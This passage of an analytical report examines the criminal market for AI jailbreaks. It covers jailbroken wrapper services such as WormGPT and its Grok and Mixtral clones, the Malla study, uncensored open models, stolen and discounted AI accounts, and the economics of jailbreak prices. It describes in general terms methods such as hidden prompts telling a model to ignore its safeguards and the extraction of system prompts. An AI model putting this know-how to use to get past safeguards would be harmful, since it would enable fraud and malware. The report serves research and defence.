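The Cambridge researchers acknowledge that their sample excludes closed groups and larger criminal organisations, and that the study does not try to cover governments. Forum members may also have moved to Telegram or Discord, leaving the forums less important than they were. The researchers still expect a major advance elsewhere to spread to the forums eventually. This seems likely for a technique that many people use, but a government's hackers would have no reason to sell a good jailbreak to strangers and would probably try to keep it from spreading.

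*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) examines how often people openly mention crime in the posts that start threads, on a forum with nearly 300,000 users. Measurements like this could help show whether forum members are more guarded about jailbreaks than they are in general, although they would miss anything that nobody mentions.

### Sharing in private channels

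Within months of ChatGPT's release, some people were already trying to hide jailbreaks. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered prompts from Reddit, prompt-sharing websites, open datasets and Discord, a chat service whose groups people join through invitation links. They had 666 jailbreak prompts by May 2023 and concluded that people were deliberately moving from public platforms to private ones.

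A later version of their paper covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts up to December 2023. Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. After September 2023, more of the new prompt families appeared on websites, where people had begun to package a prompt and a model together as a service. The shift to private channels was therefore only partial, and some sharing became more public.

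One family of prompts stayed private on Discord for 109 days before it reached the websites, and it took 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was probably deliberate, because Discord users had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, where developers might detect them.

Even so, these Discord groups weren't very secret. Shen and colleagues found them through a public directory, by checking the 20 largest groups that matched a search for ChatGPT. This search would have missed groups that don't advertise themselves, which might well keep a jailbreak private for longer than 142 days.

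### What security companies found

Security companies publish much faster than academics and can sometimes get more information. ZeroFox, for example, communicates with criminals directly through covert channels. Its report of 16 June 2026 covers claims people made around the release of Fable 5 a week earlier.

ZeroFox saw a claim to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt. It also saw a member of a vetted forum ask whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on Anthropic's new models, and say that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. On 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude Opus 4.8. ZeroFox found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on offer on Telegram.

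ZeroFox documented these claims but reports no test of whether they were true. One claim might have been testable, because the person who said they had bypassed the system prompt shared a demonstration and a complete file. However, there was little time to test it before the US restrictions came on 12 June and Anthropic suspended the model. The claim concerned only restrictions on cybersecurity topics, so even if true, it wasn't evidence of a universal jailbreak. The suspension also makes the lack of Telegram offers less informative, since few customers would pay to bypass the safeguards of a model they couldn't use.

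Rapid7 published its market survey five days before ZeroFox's report. The company is sceptical about many of the brands and says the smaller ones are often short-lived rebrandings of public models. The original WormGPT closed in August 2023, and Rapid7 says the newer products under that name share none of the original's code. It also notes the lack of much independent verification of what GhostGPT, a chatbot sold through Telegram, can do.

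Elsewhere, Rapid7 is less cautious, saying that both novices and sophisticated criminals use WormGPT to generate working exploit scripts quickly, and that FraudGPT lets beginners run large and convincing frauds. It supports neither claim with test results or reports from customers. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether such tools were useful, and no significant evidence of success with them. Both accounts could be true if satisfied customers stay on Telegram and say nothing on the forums, but Rapid7 would need to show that there are many such customers.

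Both companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Rapid7's survey ends with a long list of recommended defences, and ZeroFox recommends monitoring criminal forums, which is part of its business. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Dupont and colleagues also criticise the industry's marketing, although they relied on a security company for their data. As an example of exaggeration from outside the industry, they cite a report from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, which experienced security professionals quickly debunked.

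The security companies behind these reports have a commercial interest, but ZeroFox had nothing to gain by saying it found no offers for the newest models, and Rapid7 had little to gain by dismissing so many brands as hype. Those statements deserve more trust than the claims about how useful the products are. ReliaQuest, another security company, also describes a market focused much more on gaining access to AI than on innovation, because building a good offensive tool is expensive and difficult. This agrees with what the academics found.

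### From a forum post to the developer

None of these researchers measured how long a developer takes to learn about a jailbreak posted on a forum. A company that collects posts automatically could pass on a warning within a day or so. In November 2025 Flare was gathering about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces. Public reports take longer. ZeroFox published its report eight days after the Telegram claim and six days after the claim about Fable 5, without saying whether it had told Anthropic.

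If shared jailbreaks rarely last more than a week, many of those in a report like ZeroFox's may have stopped working by the time it comes out. Developers must often find out in other ways. They may read the forums themselves or notice strange requests in their logs. When a developer finds a jailbreak through its logs, a forum post might speed up the discovery only by encouraging more people to use the jailbreak.

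Developers seem to have been slower to block jailbreaks in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the most popular families on three versions of GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The March version answered forbidden questions 69% of the time with these prompts and the June version 67%, so a jailbreak could easily keep working for three months. The November version answered only 10%. It also refused harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, when the researchers attached old prompts that no longer worked. This suggests that OpenAI had trained the model, or a filter around it, to recognise the prompts themselves. If so, OpenAI had probably seen them or similar ones. Rewording the prompts restored some of their effect.

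Less popular prompts also became much less effective, but a few still worked well. On the November version, the best of the 55 popular prompts succeeded 48% of the time, while three of the 129 prompts from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Two of those three came from Discord. This fits the idea that a jailbreak lasts longer when fewer people share it, although three prompts are too few to prove it.

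## Services bought, dissected or leaked

Forum posts show what sellers promise and what customers think of the product. Investigators have to buy a product, take it apart or get hold of its code to find out what it contains. Academics and security companies have done this with a growing number of criminal AI services since 2023. Most of the products they could identify contained either a model that seldom refuses anyway or a jailbreak resembling ones already in public, though only a model's developer knows for certain whether it had seen a given jailbreak before.

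### How investigators identify a hidden model

A wrapper's customers see only a brand name and a chat window, but an investigator may be able to identify the underlying model from the wrapper's instructions, network traffic or answers.

Investigators can often get a wrapper to repeat its hidden instructions, which can reveal both the jailbreak and the model. Lin and colleagues used this method to recover the 52 hidden prompts mentioned earlier. When they tested it on 143 chatbots whose instructions were visible, it worked on 93%, and the recovered text was close to the original. But a chatbot can misidentify the model it runs on, and a seller can instruct it not to answer. TechRadar's *Watch out AI fans* describes a seller who added such an instruction after researchers got the chatbot to name its model.

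Messages between the customer's browser and the seller's server sometimes contain the model's name. Messages from a service called EscapeGPT contained the name of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a label for a jailbreak. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified the models behind 30 of 52 websites by monitoring traffic, and the rest from settings pages and users' discussions. A seller can defeat traffic monitoring by passing every request through a server that removes the model's name.

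If the model's name is missing, an investigator can compare the service's answers with those of known models. Lin and colleagues sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, repeating each request six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. They then trained a classifier to identify which model had written an answer. Its precision and recall were both 0.87, so about 87% of the answers it attributed to a model came from that model, and it recognised about 87% of each model's answers. It matched three services to models, and the matches were consistent with the services' own claims or traffic. But the classifier could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have misidentified a service that ran on any other model.

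Source code is better evidence than any of these because it shows which model the program calls. Investigators have obtained it for only a few products, because the seller supplied the program itself or somebody leaked it.

### WormGPT

WormGPT's creator announced the project on Hack Forums in March 2023 and began selling it in June. The creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had always used GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts GPT-J 6B among the earliest uncensored models. If he was telling the truth, WormGPT contained no jailbreak.

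WormGPT's creator had told forum members that it was better than a jailbroken ChatGPT, which he called unreliable. In the interview he said that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* quotes the post that closed the project that August, in which the makers conceded that a well-known jailbreak would do at least as well. The creator said that by then he had blocked several subjects on WormGPT, including ransomware and financial crime.

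Sancho and Ciancaglini of Trend Micro wrote in *Hype vs. Reality* that WormGPT was probably the only custom model on Hack Forums. Four rivals, FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, appeared on a single Telegram channel in July 2023. The two researchers doubted that anyone could have paid to develop four models at once, and they found no proof that any of the four worked. They guessed that the products were wrappers that added a jailbreak to each request and sent it to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Sophos saw little sign that forum members were inventing their own jailbreaks.

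### The Malla study

Lin and colleagues tested such guesses by shopping for the services. They coined the name "Malla" for malicious applications built on language models, and reported on 212 of them from 2023. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground forums and marketplaces and found only 14 commercial services. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people can build a chatbot on someone else's model. The researchers counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer in three attempts at a malicious request.

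The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven and receiving two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked how well it performed, and refused to sell. They did not obtain DarkBARD either. The figure of 212 therefore includes five services that the researchers never used.

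The researchers found eight underlying models. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5, 16 used versions of Claude, six used GPT-4, and two used Pygmalion-13B, an uncensored open-weight model. Among the paid services, XXXGPT, BadGPT and EscapeGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, the two older OpenAI models that the researchers counted as uncensored, and their code contained no jailbreak. The classifier matched DarkGPT to Davinci-003 and FreedomGPT to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2.

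Sancho and Ciancaglini were right that Evil-GPT was a wrapper around an OpenAI model, so its seller depended on OpenAI. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT all stopped working when OpenAI retired both Davinci models in January 2024.

### Were the 182 jailbreaks new?

The study collected 182 jailbreak prompts. Anyone could read 127 of them on the web pages of free chatbots. The researchers extracted another 52 from chatbots that hid their instructions, and took the last three from the paid services CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT. About 70% of the prompts were therefore public before the study began, though OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been looking for them.

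The researchers compared the prompts with 744 public ones and found similar language. EscapeGPT's prompt, which they partly recovered, gave the model much the same role as a prompt on a public website. They do not report checking every prompt for a public match, so a few may have been original. But a seller hardly needed an original prompt, since 96 of the public ones still worked on GPT-3.5 when the researchers tested them with a request for malicious code.

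They also compared the services' code with code they got from GPT-3.5 using public jailbreaks. They measured similarity as the proportion of all elements in two pieces of code that appear in both. MakerGPT's code scored up to 0.84 against the public-jailbreak code but no more than 0.45 against code from other services. Its average scores were closer, at 0.20 and 0.17 respectively. Part of the difference in the highest scores comes from the size of the two collections. There were 3,908 answers from public jailbreaks and only 146 from the services, so a close match was much more likely among the public-jailbreak answers. One model will also often write similar code for the same request whichever jailbreak is used, so the 0.84 score is not strong evidence that MakerGPT used a public jailbreak.

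Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and published the prompts, so any previously unreported jailbreak became known to the developers and the public. In March 2024, months after the researchers had told both hosting sites, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still online. Some may have stopped giving harmful answers, but a reported jailbreak can evidently remain easy to access.

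### What the products could do

To test quality, the researchers sent 31 malicious requests to each of the nine services and 198 chatbots, three times each. When they asked for malicious code, the four services on uncensored models returned code 89% to 100% of the time. The other five, which used GPT-3.5 or a jailbreak prompt, did so 14% to 78% of the time. Refusals probably explain much of the gap. When asked for a phishing page, the free chatbots refused on ethical grounds about half the time, even though most of them had jailbreak instructions.

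A jailbreak could still be worthwhile because the model behind it was better. EscapeGPT, a jailbroken GPT-3.5, produced code that compiled in 67% of attempts, slightly more than any other service. FreedomGPT almost always answered, but it produced code that compiled in only 21% of attempts.

Most of the code that compiled also got past VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus scanners. Two security professionals reviewed 30 such samples and judged 26 of them malicious. The services failed at the harder task of exploiting two specific, publicly known software flaws. They wrote 22 programs for this that compiled, but none worked. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for copies of the services' output among real attacks and found none, though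 they had only 71 real phishing emails to compare.

These results are dated because the models behind them are from 2023 or earlier, but they still show why a product's output is a poor measure of its jailbreak. A service may produce bad malware because the jailbreak often fails or because the model is weak, and these explanations have opposite implications for how well the developer's safeguards work.

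The study's best-known figure is $28,325, the total of 84 payments made between 20 July and 12 September 2023 to two cryptocurrency addresses that the researchers identified as WormGPT's. The amounts matched WormGPT's prices. But the researchers never received the product, and other would-be customers also complained of paying for nothing, so the total reflects what people would pay for the promise of an unrestricted AI. The last payment came five weeks after the project's announced closure on 8 August, so some of the money may have gone to someone else using the name.

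### WormGPT becomes a brand

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two versions that Cato Networks examined in 2025. Both were offered on BreachForums, one by the account xzin0vich and the other by keanu. The first ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the second on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* dates the advertisements to 26 October 2024 and 25 February 2025.

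Cato's researchers used their own jailbreaks to make the Grok version reveal its hidden instructions, which told Grok to ignore its safeguards. The researcher Vitaly Simonovich called these instructions a custom jailbreak, but also told The Record that the problem was not a vulnerability in either model. Both statements can be true if "vulnerability" means a programming fault.

The Grok version is a better candidate for an unreported jailbreak than anything in the Malla study. Its custom instructions worked on a commercial model that xAI monitors, and xAI did not respond when reporters asked about them. Still, the instructions seem to have been fairly simple. If a seller can get past a model's safeguards mainly by telling it to ignore them, other people have probably found the same weakness, and the developer may have too. Simonovich thought that xAI could look for the instructions and cut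 off the accounts that used them, though sellers would then change the wording. Mistral can't do this with Mixtral, because anyone can run their own copy.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two more products in late 2025. WormGPT 4, whose sales campaign began around 27 September, wrote a working script to encrypt a victim's files. Its makers would neither confirm nor deny that it relied on a jailbreak. KawaiiGPT was free. Its creator claimed it was a custom model but mentioned work involving Grok and Claude in a Telegram update, which suggests that at least part of KawaiiGPT may have been a wrapper around those models.

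Unit 42 calls both products purpose-built malicious models but shows only their output. Either a retrained open-weight model or a jailbroken commercial one could have produced the same script. Without the hidden instructions, the traffic or the code, nobody can tell whether xAI, Anthropic or anyone else had a flaw to fix.

### Models that need no jailbreak

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models. These gave people an alternative to depending on a jailbreak. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the Malla study, collected 17,104 models, most of them by searching for words such as "uncensored". Testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a program to infer which were uncensored from their descriptions and from the models and data used to make them.

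That figure overstates the variety on offer, because about three-quarters of the models were compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper hardware. "Uncensored" models also still refuse some requests. In a check of 84 of them, they answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

Download counts are a poor measure of criminal use. The most popular model on the list, Mistral-7B, had almost 20 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose model that Mistral released without safeguards. Of the 52 websites that the researchers traced to uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Many of the 52 also let customers choose an ordinary model such as GPT-4o, but the study does not establish whether any of these ordinary models were jailbroken.

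Skilled forum members wrote guides to building an uncensored chatbot at home and presented them as an alternative to WormGPT and FraudGPT. A criminal who follows such a guide doesn't need a jailbreak and never appears in a developer's logs. Sellers of jailbroken access therefore have to offer a model clearly better than the free ones.

Xanthorox, one of the most prominent criminal AI brands of 2025, seems to have been selling a jailbroken Gemini, since Trend Micro's researchers and Google both traced it to that model. Google could presumably read what the accounts it disabled had sent, so it would have learned the jailbreak if it didn't already know it. Unless Google published the jailbreak, it then became confidential, known to Google but not to the public.

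### From tutorial to product

A jailbreak can pass through several degrees of secrecy. In 2026, for example, a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim turned Claude jailbreaks into a product. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trim first appeared on a Russian-language forum on 31 March with a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus. Another member replied in technical detail and confirmed that the methods worked. Trim claimed a 90% success rate for one of them, but also recommended several Chinese models for when Claude still refused.

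On 21 June, 82 days later, Trim returned to advertise AI Pentest Checker, an automated service that looks for weaknesses in websites. According to the advertisement, Claude Opus 4.8 examined the most serious weaknesses, and the Chinese model GLM-5 wrote reports on how to exploit them. The service also included 14 conventional scanning tools, so much of it would have worked without a jailbreak. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

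The methods were never very secret. Trim had shared them with everyone on the forum before trying to make money from them, and Cato's researchers were reading the forum. Anthropic could have learned of them there too, or from its own logs. The prompt inside the finished product may have been better hidden, though offering the product to 50 strangers made a leak more likely. Trim said the prompt derived from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, which had come out only 12 days earlier.

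Trim had an obvious reason to say that the March methods still worked in June, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no independent test. If they did work, they had survived for nearly three months after their author posted them on a forum, although members say that shared jailbreaks usually last a week or a few days. Trim may also have replaced some of them by then. A seller can revise the prompts inside a product without telling customers, so a product can outlast a tutorial, which becomes useless once the developer has blocked everything in it.

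### Kriminal, Luciferus and a leaked service

In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown traced Kriminal to Grok. The WormGPT version that ran on Grok had gone on sale 18 months earlier. Kriminal's exact instructions may have been new, but by then xAI had good reason to know that people were reselling its model this way.

Luciferus appeared the same month. Markovic reports that Sophos found it advertised on the forum Exploit on 24 August. The seller claimed to have his own model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. When researchers asked the cheapest version for a program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied source code, which they did not run. Sophos pointed out that such a service can outlast a jailbroken ChatGPT or Claude.

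Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and at ITMO University in St Petersburg studied the leaked source code of the supposed hacking AI that turned out to be an ordinary Mistral model. Kommersant reported their results on 1 December 2026. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had bought access. The model based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The service had neither the advertised port scanning, which searches a computer for ways in over a network, nor the promised generator of viruses that change their own code to avoid detection.

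A leak is unusually good evidence because it can include information the seller would hide from customers. This one exposed the invented features and the number of people who had paid for them. WormGPT's creator also claimed about 200 customers in August 2023. Two services are far too few to estimate the size of the market, but they suggest that even a well-known brand may have only a few hundred buyers.

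The same researchers estimated that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. This puts a rough limit on what a jailbreak is worth to a criminal hacker, because anyone will be able to download the same abilities, without safeguards, within about a year. Even a five-month lead can be very valuable to someone attacking systems now, especially if the newest models can find flaws that older ones miss.

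### What investigators could not buy

Investigators found nearly all these products through advertisements, public websites or a leak. They could not have found a service this way if its seller accepted only customers he already knew. Sellers' caution limits the evidence even on advertised products. In the Malla study, one seller refused to deal with the researchers because they asked too many questions. Someone with a valuable jailbreak would have more reason to be careful than the seller of a repackaged Mistral model.

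The advertised products are probably worse than the invitation-only ones, because a fraudster with nothing to sell has to keep finding strangers to cheat, while someone with a working jailbreak for a leading model might do better selling to a few trusted customers. Nobody knows how many invitation-only services exist. Dissecting a service also shows only how it worked on the day of the test, since the seller can switch to another model or a newer jailbreak the next day.

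The table lists the products discussed here. "Inferred" means investigators identified the model from its answers, with some support from the service's own claims or traffic.

| Service | Year | Underlying model | Was a jailbreak involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J 6B, according to its creator | No |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | 2023 | Not named | Yes |
| XXXGPT | 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Yes |
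| EscapeGPT | 2023 | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | Yes, similar to a public one |
| BadGPT | 2023 | GPT-3.5 | None identified |
| Evil-GPT | 2023 | Davinci-003 | No |
| WolfGPT | 2023 | Davinci-002 | No |
| DarkGPT | 2023 | Davinci-003 (inferred) | No |
| FreedomGPT | 2023 | Uncensored Llama 2 (inferred) | No |
| FraudGPT, DarkBERT, DarkBARD, BlackHatGPT | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| WormGPT version sold by xzin0vich | 2024 | Mixtral | Yes, on an open-weight model |
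| WormGPT version sold by keanu | 2025 | Grok | Yes |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | Gemini and other commercial products | Probably |
| KawaiiGPT | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Pentest Checker | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, according to its seller | Yes, according to its seller |
| Kriminal | 2026 | Grok | Yes |
| Luciferus | 2026 | Possibly Qwen | Probably not |
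| Leaked service, not named | 2026 | A Mistral model | Only instructions to pose as unrestricted |

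## Prices and the trade in accounts

A leading AI model may be easy to break if a working jailbreak for it sells for a few dollars, and is probably hard to break if nobody will sell one for less than $100,000. Most AI goods on criminal markets are cheap, but the low prices have several possible explanations besides weak safeguards, and most of these would apply even if the best models were very hard to break.

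### Price as a measure of security

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. A system that costs $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same flaw ten times.

A company can put an upper limit on this cost by offering to buy a flaw. If someone sells the company a flaw for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To find a lower limit, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. If a $5,000 reward then goes unclaimed, presumably nobody can find another flaw for less. In a comparison of leading models, FAR.AI estimated a similar cost through testing and found no universal jailbreak for Fable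 5 below $14,000.

Schechter's method needs precautions that criminal markets mostly lack. A trusted third party checks that the exploit works and that the buyer paid the stated price. The seller also agrees not to sell it to anyone else, so the price has to cover the whole cost of finding it. Without that agreement, someone who spent $2,000 finding a jailbreak could recover the money by selling copies to 200 people for $10 each. The price of a copy would then understate the cost of finding the jailbreak by a factor of 200.

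Prices are also a misleading guide to how strong a model's safeguards are if buyers have a cheap substitute. Nobody will pay $5,000 for a way past Claude's safeguards if a free model does the job nearly as well.

Even a well-run reward scheme misses some flaws. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) points out that the developer won't hear about a flaw if its finder would rather exploit it than take the reward, or if the black market pays more. The most serious unreported jailbreaks are likely to be kept from developers for one of these reasons.

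### What jailbreaks and criminal chatbots cost

Almost all the published prices are asking prices from advertisements, and prices for jailbreak prompts are the hardest to find. ZeroFox gives no figures for the cheap prompts reportedly sold on Telegram, and the Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models didn't name a price. Some prompts are free, including the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak that its author posted in full on a forum.

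Criminal chatbots often have price lists. Kriminal, which resold jailbroken access to Grok, lists five price tiers on a public page, according to Todd. The leaked hacking AI that turned out to be an ordinary Mistral model cost between $60 and $700. Rapid7 found that the smaller brands start at a few dozen dollars, while professional-grade systems can cost thousands. It warns that prices are volatile and says customers at the top of the market are paying for a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools. A high price is therefore not good evidence of a rare jailbreak.

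Some sellers say they don't need an account with an AI company. Paubox, an email security company, describes a service called MessiahGPT, whose operator claims to have built its model from scratch. Researchers couldn't verify this claim. If it is true, no AI company can suspend the service.

### Accounts at up to 97% off

Account prices are much better documented. In September 2026 the Financial Times interviewed John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. According to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Google's researchers had found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. AI companies watch for abuse and ban accounts, so some sellers promise free replacements.

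In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described attacks that had cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. "LLMjacking" means using a language model at somebody else's expense, usually through a stolen key or login. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026) summarises Google's findings about intermediaries that pool stolen keys and sell subscriptions to them. One, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use. In the incident Google investigated, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Google estimated that Jet Night cost the victim nearly $1 million, roughly the price of 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

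Poison Claude, the discount service mentioned earlier, relies on free credit. Okta, a company that sells login software, investigated it in the summer of 2026. The operators say they collect accounts with introductory credit from Amazon's cloud service, which offers Claude, and send customers' requests through them. Customers pay 5% to 15% of the official price per token, the unit of text by which AI companies bill. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Ecomagent, a similar service that says it uses credit meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000 users.

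Stolen logins are plentiful. Data from 5,871 infected computers appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August. Okta analysed the data and found thousands of unexpired login tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*).

Other sellers also advertise large discounts. eSentire, a security company, found someone renting out shared ChatGPT Plus accounts. Techzine reported in January 2026 on a marketplace for hijacked access. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a reseller that offered GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, for about 5% of the official price.

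| What is for sale | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts on Telegram | "Low-cost", with no figure | ZeroFox |
| Smaller criminal chatbots | From a few dozen dollars | Rapid7 |
| FraudGPT, in mid-2023 | A few hundred dollars a month | Rapid7 |
| Professional-grade criminal AI systems | Up to thousands of dollars | Rapid7 |
| Phishing tools from criminal AI services | $8 | Paubox |
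| Shared ChatGPT Plus account | $6.99 for a month, $34.99 for a year | eSentire |
| Hijacked access through one marketplace | 40–60% off | Techzine |
| Jet Night subscription | About $60 a month | Antipov |
| Claude through Poison Claude | 85–95% off | Okta |
| GLM through a reseller | $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 officially | Pogorelec |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Up to 97% off | 凤凰网 |

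These discounts are evidence of how easy it is to steal logins and abuse free trials, but not of how easy it is to jailbreak a model, since the buyer should still get the usual refusals. Many customers may have no criminal purpose. Okta says people use such services to save money, hide their identity, or because they live in China and can't easily get American models.

The account trade affects who learns about a jailbreak. Poison Claude's operators would see any jailbreak sent through their service and might sell it. Okta cites reporting that similar services in China also make money from their customers' prompts. Anthropic would receive the same text, but if it banned the account, the operators could send the customer's next request through another one. The jailbreak could therefore spread among criminals without entering the public record.

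Stolen access can also look like a jailbreak. Pogorelec describes a hacking tool that runs on customers' stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, and writes that this sidesteps the companies' safety training. But the tool must either contain a jailbreak or make requests the models would accept anyway, perhaps because they look like legitimate security testing. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which the security company Bitsight couldn't verify.

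### Why a jailbreak might be cheap

Some jailbreaks are probably cheap because they are easy to find. Forum members thought DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak, and FAR.AI's lowest estimate of the cost of jailbreaking a leading model was less than a hundredth of its highest.

This explanation is less convincing for Claude. If a $20 prompt from Telegram qualified for a reward like the $15,000 to $20,000 mentioned on a vetted forum, the buyer could report it and earn hundreds of times the price. Schechter expected such resale to stop flaws from selling for less than the reward, but only if people could report them anonymously. Some criminals may be unwilling to identify themselves or ineligible for the reward. Otherwise, the cheap prompts for Claude probably don't work, don't unblock enough to qualify, or are already known to Anthropic.

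A jailbreak may also be cheap because shared ones usually stop working within about a week. If a prompt saves a fraudster $20 a day and lasts five days, it is worth at most $100 to him, even if somebody spent months finding it. Account sellers also seem to expect their accounts to be short-lived. The seller that eSentire found charged only five times as much for a year as for a month, and guaranteed a replacement only during the first month. A jailbreak that lasted 180 days would save the same fraudster $3,600. If keeping a jailbreak private makes it last much longer, the best ones may be worth far more than the copies on sale.

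Uncensored models also hold prices down. Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. According to Pogorelec, mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply as skilled members switched to running models themselves. For them, a Claude jailbreak is worth only as much as Claude's advantage over the alternatives. That advantage may be negligible for writing phishing emails but large for finding new software flaws.

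Demand for jailbreaks has continued despite the alternatives. Jailbreaking was still the biggest topic on the forums, and discussion of it grew by about 75% during the study, compared with 45% for AI in general.

### When buyers can't tell good from bad

Prices can also collapse because buyers don't know what they are getting. The economist George Akerlof explained this with used cars, some of which are "lemons" with defects that only the seller knows about. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) applies a simple version of the argument to criminal markets.

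Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could judge quality, every owner could sell at a price that suited both sides, but buyers who can't judge it will pay only what an average car is worth to them.

At a price of $10,000, every owner would sell. The average car would be worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers would offer at most $7,500. Owners who value their cars at more than that would then withdraw, which would lower the average value to owners to $3,750 and the most that buyers would pay to $5,625. The same thing happens at any lower price p, because the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and only 3p/4 to a buyer. No cars are sold, although each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

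Jailbreak prompts fit this theory well. A seller can fake a screenshot, and a buyer who sees the prompt no longer needs to pay for it. Even an honest demonstration can't show that the prompt will still work next week. A wrapper partly solves these problems because customers can try it without seeing the prompt.

Accounts are easier to check. Kirk found sellers offering stolen login tokens with "checkers", programs that test whether the tokens still work. But sellers can still mislead buyers about a working account. Okta describes a seller who charged $40 for a free-trial account and falsely claimed that it would become a paid membership when the trial ended. BreachForums had already banned this seller, who found other ways to reach customers.

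Herley and Florêncio studied reports on chat channels where criminals sold stolen card numbers and other goods. Cheats, known as "rippers", took payment and delivered nothing, or sold worthless data. The risk of meeting one works like a tax on every purchase. In one example, a working card number lets a buyer commit $35 of fraud, but the asking price is $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money on average, the price makes sense only if 80% of the numbers come from rippers. Out of 1,000 sales, the honest sellers would earn $700 and the rippers $2,800.

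Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with people they trust. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the market to split into two tiers, with organised groups making most of the money in private. The open channels would contain newcomers, people looking for partners, rippers, and sellers who couldn't profit from their goods themselves. The goods on open sale would mostly be "easy to acquire, but hard to monetize".

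Unlike a stolen card number, a jailbreak can be sold many times while the finder keeps using it, but every copy makes the developer more likely to notice. Suppose a fraudster can make $500 a month from a jailbreak that would last six months in private. He would earn $3,000 by keeping it, but not much more than $1,000 by selling it to 50 people for $20 each, because it would then stop working within about a week. Someone with no use for the jailbreak would sell it, so the jailbreaks on open sale are likely to be the less valuable ones.

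The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the studies behind the argument didn't observe any completed sales. Malla provides a small direct test: three of the ten services bought for the study never arrived. If buyers faced a 30% risk of getting nothing and wanted to double their money on average, they would still pay up to $350 for a jailbreak worth $1,000. For the price to fall to $20, 96% of the jailbreaks on sale would have to be worthless. That is possible if most are fake or out of date, but cheating alone probably doesn't explain the low prices. Even a genuine jailbreak is worth less because it doesn't work for long and buyers can use uncensored models instead.

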